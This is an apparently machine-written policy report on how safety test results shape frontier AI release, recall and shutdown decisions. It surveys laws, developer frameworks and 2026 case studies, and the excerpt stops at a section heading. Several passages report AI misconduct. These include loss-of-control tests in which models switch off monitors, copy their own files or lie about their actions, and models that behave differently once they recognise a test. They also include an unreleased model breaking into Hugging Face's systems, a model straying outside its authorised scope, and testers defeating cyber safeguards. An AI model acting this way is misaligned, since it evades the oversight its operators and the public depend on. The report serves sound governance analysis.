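# How regulators can make AI developers disclose the way safety test results decide the release, recall and shutdown of frontier models

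## The tests, the decisions and the regulators involved

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies train them. Before a developer (a "provider" in EU law) puts a new model to use, its staff, and sometimes outsiders, run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, or tends to do, in areas where the harm could be very large. The results should then inform the developer's decisions about releasing, recalling or shutting down the model. Governments in the EU, the US and the UK have begun to ask developers how the results affect these decisions, and some now require an answer by law.

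The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Each company decided for itself that this uncertainty called for more safeguards, and that the safeguards were enough to allow release. To check those decisions, a regulator needs the companies' reasoning as well as the test scores.

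Each law sets its own threshold for the models it covers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that the state puts its heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which triggers its strictest duties, at a tenth of that amount of computing, and it applies no revenue test.

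### Four risks and a test for each

The worry about biological weapons is that a model could give someone with little training the practical knowledge that otherwise takes years in a laboratory to acquire. The most direct test is a controlled trial in which researchers randomly divide people without a background in biology into two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. They attempt the same tasks, such as planning how to grow a virus and working out why a step failed. Experts grade the work without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' results is the model's "uplift". Researchers do not let participants make dangerous pathogens, so the tasks use harmless organisms or written plans instead. The trials are also slow, so developers often use question sets about laboratory troubleshooting.

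To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers build a copy of a company network, plant weaknesses in it and hide a string of text on a machine that an intruder can reach only by getting past several defences. They give the model a command line and a goal, then record whether it retrieves the string, how many of the steps it completes and how much human help it needs. Security specialists call this exercise capture the flag. The danger is no longer confined to the laboratory. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out its frontier AI law, reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

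Loss of control means that a model acts outside human direction in a way people cannot readily correct or stop. In one common test, the model is given a long office task on a simulated computer system, where the files include a memo about its operators' plan to replace it. Testers count the runs in which the model switches off a monitoring program, copies what it takes to be its own files to another machine, or gives a false account of its actions. The test measures what a model tends to do, which can change if the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a clean record may show only that the model recognised the test.

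Harmful manipulation, which some documents call "influence" risk, is the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour at scale through deception or coercion. A typical experiment asks participants how strongly they agree with a claim, has them talk to a model instructed to change their minds, and then asks again. A comparison group talks to the model about something unrelated or reads a persuasive text written by a human. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings. The experiment cannot easily separate manipulation from honest persuasion, because a good argument can shift a participant's score as much as deception does. Someone has to read the conversations to tell which occurred.

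The EU Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists all four risks for assessment. US state law is narrower. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois, like California and New York, counts the following as a "catastrophic risk": expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to a crime such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight; and evasion of the developer's or user's control. The list omits manipulation, so a developer could find that its model deceives people very effectively and not have to tell these states under the catastrophic-risk duties, unless the finding also bore on one of the listed harms.

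### What a result can decide

Developers try to decide in advance how they will respond to a given test result. They set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require specified safeguards or a halt, and publish them in a policy called a safety framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering out misuse, limiting access, monitoring use, and protecting the model's files from theft. Residual risk is the risk judged to remain after safeguards are applied. A deployment gate is a point that a model may not pass until specified conditions are met.

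The first decision point comes before internal deployment, the use of a model inside the developer's own company. Engineers often use a new model for coding and experiments well before the public hears of it. If the model tends to evade its controls, the danger begins at this stage, when no customer or outside researcher can notice. The decision point before public release comes later and gets most of the attention.

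Developers can also restrict a release by limiting who may use a model, or for what. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, a US executive order of June 2026 allows government officials up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. A draft from May, which the White House rejected, would have allowed up to 90 days.

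Withdrawal, recall and emergency shutdown are different steps that can follow a model's release, though people tend to confuse them. Withdrawal stops new users from getting the model, but those who already have it may keep using it. Recall takes a model that people already use out of service. An emergency shutdown is an order to stop running a model immediately because grave harm is imminent, and it can extend to the developer's internal use.

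How much a recall achieves depends on who holds the model's weights. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights of their leading models on their own computers, or on those of cloud companies under contract, and sell access over the internet. Recalling such a model is technically simple, because every user loses it as soon as the developer stops answering requests. The developer can also switch off a single function or block access from a single country, and can restore service if the alarm proves false. The decision is still hard, because a recall would disrupt hospitals, banks and software firms that have built the model into their work.

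Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot fully recall these models. The developer can withdraw a model by deleting the file from its own page and asking other sites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. A change of licence might make further use unlawful but would not prevent it, and users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The decision whether to publish is therefore the last one that can be fully enforced, and evidence that reaches a regulator a month after publication comes too late to bring the model back. If a closed model's weights are stolen, the developer may not be able to recall it fully either, so any account of whether a recall would work should cover the security of the weights.

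### Six questions for a decision record

Laws and company policies have various names for the written account of such a decision. "Decision record" will serve as a common label, and a complete one answers six questions:

1. What did the evaluation find?
2. Against which threshold did the developer compare the finding?
3. Which safeguards did the developer put in place?
4. What risk remained with those safeguards working?
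5. What did the developer decide?
6. Who made the decision, and on whose advice?

A hypothetical example shows how the answers depend on each other. Suppose that 30 percent of novices with a model plan a laboratory procedure correctly, against 20 percent without it. Whether that is alarming depends on the threshold. If the threshold in the framework is "meaningful" help, with no number, the developer can decide what that means after seeing the result. Suppose next that the developer adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions. The 30 percent was measured without the filter, so it no longer describes the product that customers will use, and somebody must test the filter and estimate what still gets through. The sixth question matters because a chief executive may have overruled a safety team that advised delay, and readers could not tell this from the announcement.

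In their summary of developments, Bengio and colleagues report that developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices. The summary does not give the thresholds, the remaining risk or the people who judged that risk acceptable. A single sentence has little room for more, but an outsider would need that information to disagree with the decision to release.

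### Who gets the answers

Some of these answers are unsafe to publish. Notes detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat a biological trial might also help someone cause the harm the trial tests for, and a description of a software flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. California's SB 813, an act on outside assessors, lets assessors redact their reports to the state to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and generally requires them to describe and justify the redactions, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

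The public, which includes customers, journalists and rival developers, therefore gets the least detail. It sees only the safety framework and the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A regulator can receive more in confidence. Developers that sign the EU Code send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Documents alone are not enough for outside experts. An independent evaluator has to run tests on the model itself, and an auditor, who checks whether a developer kept to its framework or to the law, has to see internal records and talk to staff.

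*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, argued for using several of these channels together, an approach it called "trust but verify". It recommended public-facing information, third-party evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, safeguards for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. Under California's SB 53, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe it, companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. However, officials can verify only what they have the access and skill to examine. A mandatory outside audit would have helped, but SB 53 left out that provision from an earlier California bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls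 Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

### The instruments and their status in December 2026

Of the three state laws on frontier developers, only California's SB 53 already applies. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the bill's signing on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (Deschamps Marquis, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 begins to take effect on the same day. Its state disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from 2027, and its safety framework and audit requirements from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

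California's two newer acts, both dated 9 September 2026, concern the people who check developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", but does not require developers to hire one. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 is stricter, but its deadline is later. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the deadline for a public registry of AI auditors and as the date from which unregistered people may not conduct the audits the act covers.

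Most of what the federal government asks of AI developers is voluntary. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes both the White House accord of September 2026 and the government's cybersecurity evaluations as voluntary safeguards. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) published *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December. None of the three panelists she covered predicted one within a year.

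The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. The version of 23 July would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with a Republican colleague, released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without him. Over the past year the main federal efforts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement,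 and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

The EU has the most complete set of binding duties, which developers can choose to meet by following the Code. The UK has no statute on frontier models and relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with developers.

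| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main dates | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Published 10 July 2025 | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; applies since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
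| California SB 813 | Signed, not yet applying | Signed 9 September 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; agency's work due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Signed, not yet applying | Signed 9 September 2026; registry due, and ban on unregistered auditors starts, 1 January 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet applying | Enacted 19 December 2025; applies from 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
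| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet applying | Signed 6 July 2026; first duties 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| White House accord | Voluntary | September 2026 | None with power to enforce it |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | Introduced 23 July 2026; revision outlined 19 November 2026 | Secretary of Commerce, for emergency orders |
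| UK testing by agreement | Voluntary | Since 2023; no statute | AI Security Institute |

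## How developers turn test results into release decisions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out how a test result should lead to a decision. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Under all three frameworks, in roughly this order, staff test the model and compare the result with a threshold, the company adds safeguards, an internal body reviews the evidence, and someone senior decides. The frameworks differ in how far the earlier steps bind the person who decides.

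### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" when it would open a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

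OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, and its staff set in advance the score on each one that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

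If a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI must secure it during development and have safeguards working before release. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Staff describe the safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the residual risk. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that OpenAI does not define numerically.

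The group can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can call for reports.

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a rival releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

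For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability results, its reasoning for the decision and, for models beyond the High capability threshold, information about safeguards, with redactions where necessary. Employees may ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise the public one.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, exists to meet legal duties under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It sets a lower bar for harm, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. A regulator could then ask whether those conditions have since occurred. The document refers readers to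 the Preparedness Framework for who decides.

OpenAI's procedure is changing. In July 2026 one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No new version appears to have followed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It added that the advisory group "may" review these determinations, whereas the framework requires the group to review every covered deployment.

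### Google DeepMind's approval and Anthropic's change on pausing

Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". The newest version on its *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. When a model reaches a threshold, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. According to a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must approve the case before general availability. If so, Google DeepMind could give chosen customers limited access before the approval. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

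Anthropic's early policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced much of that structure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work, and the policy sets out procedures for publishing, redacting and externally reviewing the reports.

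The most disputed change was to Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many readers had understood the old policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and the author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The author also felt that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Researchers at GovAI favored the rewrite on balance. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried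 out the changes and how other companies reacted.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog analysis, Zvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's argument doesn't fully address this objection. A pledge that would fail under pressure is a weak guarantee, but the people who acted on it could not have known that, and they now have reason to trust Anthropic's future promises less.

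The change also makes a decision harder to check. To check whether Anthropic kept the old pledge, an outsider needed evidence about the model and its safeguards. The new pledge also requires Anthropic's estimate of its lead, which depends partly on models that rivals have not released. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, and it told TechCrunch that it had delayed the pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of new advanced models by six weeks, independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But a voluntary delay gives outsiders no rule for judging the next one.

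Anthropic has since strengthened its review process. According to its change log, version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 29 April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request external review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust must also receive regular briefings. These powers do not include a vote on releases. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has sections on how the company selects reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain.

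### The thresholds compared

Anthropic's rewritten policy relies less on fixed levels, so the table compares the other two developers. Anthropic still keeps a lower and a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The higher one covers novel weapons, according to the company's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Risk | OpenAI, lower threshold | OpenAI, higher threshold | Google DeepMind |
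|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: meaningful help that enables people with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human | Capability level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse |
| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a single high-level goal | Capability level for cyber misuse |
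| Loss of control | Tier 2 (exploratory): reliably evades detection across many kinds of test | Tier 3 (exploratory): monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control | "Tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness; critical levels for AI research ability |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Exploratory critical level |

The loss-of-control tiers come from the Frontier Governance Framework. For loss of control, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets full thresholds only for self-improvement. The High threshold is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI puts a model's ability to survive and copy itself, deliberately underperform in tests, or undermine safeguards under "research categories", which it studies without setting a threshold.

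The developers disagree most about manipulation. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests. OpenAI dropped this threshold from version 2 in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with the risk through usage rules, investigations of misuse and work on wider social measures. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a need for action by society does not excuse the developer from doing its own part.

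Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reproduces the definition. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory in March, when it published a method for testing it. Researchers usually compare people's attitudes before and after they talk to a model. In this method, they also observe whether people act on their attitudes, and they give some participants a model with explicit steering and others a model without it. The design measures both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it does so.

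OpenAI brought manipulation back into its paperwork in 2026 because the EU Code lists it. Its document for regulators names manipulation as one of four systemic risks but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. This reasoning has some merit, because the damage from an influence campaign depends on how many people it reaches, which a laboratory test does not measure. But monitoring starts only once the model is in use, and it does not work at all for a model whose weights people have downloaded. Without a threshold, regulators also have no stated level of manipulation at which OpenAI has committed to act.

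### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

A developer can compare a test result with a threshold by looking for proof that the model has crossed it, or for proof that the model has not. For several of the most capable recent models, developers have had neither.

The zone exists because many tests can give strong evidence that a model is below a threshold, but not that it has reached it. If any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would also do well on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, then a model that fails those questions is probably below the threshold. A model that passes may still be unable to help a novice in a real laboratory, where the work also depends on manual skill and equipment. OpenAI says that some of its own evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Proving this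 directly would require researchers to come close to causing the harm itself, which they do not attempt.

Failing a test for a dangerous capability doesn't fully clear a model. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities after release. This uncertainty remains even when the test itself is reliable.

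Developers therefore apply safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Safeguards are worth having whenever *pH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* is the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* is their cost. If *p* is one in ten, the harm prevented need only exceed ten times the cost, and the harms in question run to thousands of deaths. Developers also have reason to act before they are certain, because an in-depth investigation can take longer than the release schedule allows and they cannot reliably recall published or stolen weights.

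Applying safeguards as a precaution also has drawbacks. Stricter filters block legitimate biologists and security staff, and monitoring uses expensive computing. If a developer reports only that it applied the safeguards "as a precaution", readers also cannot tell whether it thought the chance that the model had crossed the capability threshold was 5 percent or 80 percent. They need that figure to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

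### GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of 2026 is OpenAI's Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, while the model was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The first of the six questions for a decision record is what the evaluation found. OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but it gave no scores and did not name the experts. It answered the second question better, by restating the Critical threshold in full.

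OpenAI was fairly specific about its safeguards. It isolated test environments, restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. It also set up automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt high-risk actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI says staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored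 activity.

It is hard to say whether this satisfied OpenAI's own halt rule. The rule requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and version 2 of the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI stopped some of the work and let the rest continue under stricter controls. That complied with the rule if the August controls were the missing standard, but not otherwise. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It does not appear to have done so before 1 September, when it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026), on further evidence, that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

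The fifth question, what the developer decided, has a clear public answer. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A limited group of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

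The weak points are the fourth and sixth questions. OpenAI's framework requires an internal assessment of the residual risk but does not list it among what the company will publish. The chief executive or a delegate approved the release under the same framework, with or without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI does not appear to have published what the group advised or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. Outsiders can therefore see that the company moved from "cannot rule out" to a public release in 27 days, but not whether anyone inside argued for taking more time.

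The public evidence also changed after the decision. On 22 September, OpenAI noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its operators intend. It added Astra's results on the new versions to the card (OpenAI 2026, change log). A regulator reconstructing the release decision would need the card as it stood on 3 September.

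### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that OpenAI had instead dropped the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

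A test result showing that a model oversteps its instructions does not by itself put the model over OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds, because those measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The result matters at the next step, when the company judges its safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to argue that a capable model is safe because it consistently follows instructions, and lists attempts to escape a container or lying to a user as evidence against that claim. If a model strays from its authorised scope, the argument is weaker, and OpenAI must rely more on monitoring and containment or withhold the model.

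That makes the second question the hardest for outsiders to answer. OpenAI has apparently not published how often the model strayed, in which tasks, or what rate it would have accepted. The third and fourth questions also remain open, because the public does not know which safeguards OpenAI tried, what risk it thought was left, or who made the decision. A developer has less need to justify withholding a model than releasing one. But if GPT-6.1 Astra or a successor is later released, outsiders without these rates could not tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had relaxed its standard. The decision also does not settle whether OpenAI will use the model internally, which the company treats as a separate stage with its own review.

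### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The company judged that the model had reached the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds but not the higher one.

The verdict is useful because it places the model between two levels, but "not reached" can mean either that the tests ruled out the higher threshold or that the evidence did not prove the model had reached it. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a threshold may write "not reached" only in the first case, while a company that waits for proof may write it in both. The answer to the second question should therefore state both the threshold and the standard of proof.

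The fourth question covers two risks here, that people get past the safeguards the lower threshold requires and that the company has misjudged whether the model reaches the higher threshold. Testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards help assess the first risk. Assessing the second requires knowing how hard the capability tests were and how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. On the sixth question, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, which gives Anthropic a way to get a second opinion, but the verdict alone does not show whether anyone used this power.

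### Safety cases, before release and before training

In release, recall and shutdown decisions, the reasoning that connects the test result to the decision is the part outsiders see least. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

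OpenAI's framework already contains the kinds of claims and evidence needed for a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. The top claim would be that nobody can use the model to cause a given severe harm. Three lesser claims could support it: the model refuses and withstands attempts to trick it, monitors catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or only trustworthy people have access. Each needs its own evidence, such as the results of expert attacks, the time staff take to block a newly found trick, or the number of accounts that testers can open undetected. A reader can then challenge a particular step and, if the monitors turn out to be slow, see which conclusions no longer hold.

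Developers could write the safety case earlier than they usually do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before a frontier training run, and by November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. The Hugging Face break-in supports doing this earlier, because the model that carried it out was unreleased and a check at public release would have come too late.

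A developer that writes its case before training has no finished model to test, so it has to argue from smaller models, forecasts and the strength of its containment. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training to study behaviour and check its safeguards. It is uncertain how far such evidence applies to a larger model, since developers train larger models to get abilities that smaller ones lack.

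OpenAI has since asked for shared rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Passing the first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor the model. They argued that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

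OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity has problems as a measure. According to InfoCom, perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

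## What a test result proves, and what must be disclosed with it

A decision record starts with the evaluation's findings, but one such as "the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts" means little by itself. Before relying on it, a regulator needs to know which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, how well people do on the same task, and how wide the error range is.

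These details show whether a test is valid. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three aspects of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the intended property, and ecological validity if its setting resembles real use. Inference validity requires that the measurement support the conclusions drawn from it. Even a careful test can lack inference validity if the developer claims more than the test measured.

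### Cyberattack tests: version, effort and safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps.

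AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same product name, so a regulator given only that name could not tell which result applied to the model on sale.

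Chance can also strongly affect a result based on only ten attempts. By the standard exact method, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with a rate of about 26 to 88 percent. Because these ranges overlap, the results on The Last Ones do not prove that the newer version is better, though the results on Cooling Tower make that more likely.

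The score also depends on how long the testers let the model work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. In later work, AISI found that raising the limits changes the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A developer could therefore report a lower score by stopping the test earlier.

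When AISI measures capability, it can switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. AISI notes that the public does not get models without these filters. The result shows what an attacker might do after getting past the filters or stealing the weights. AISI also tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in six hours developed a trick that defeated them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

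In AISI's tests of Mythos, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The biology trial and its error range

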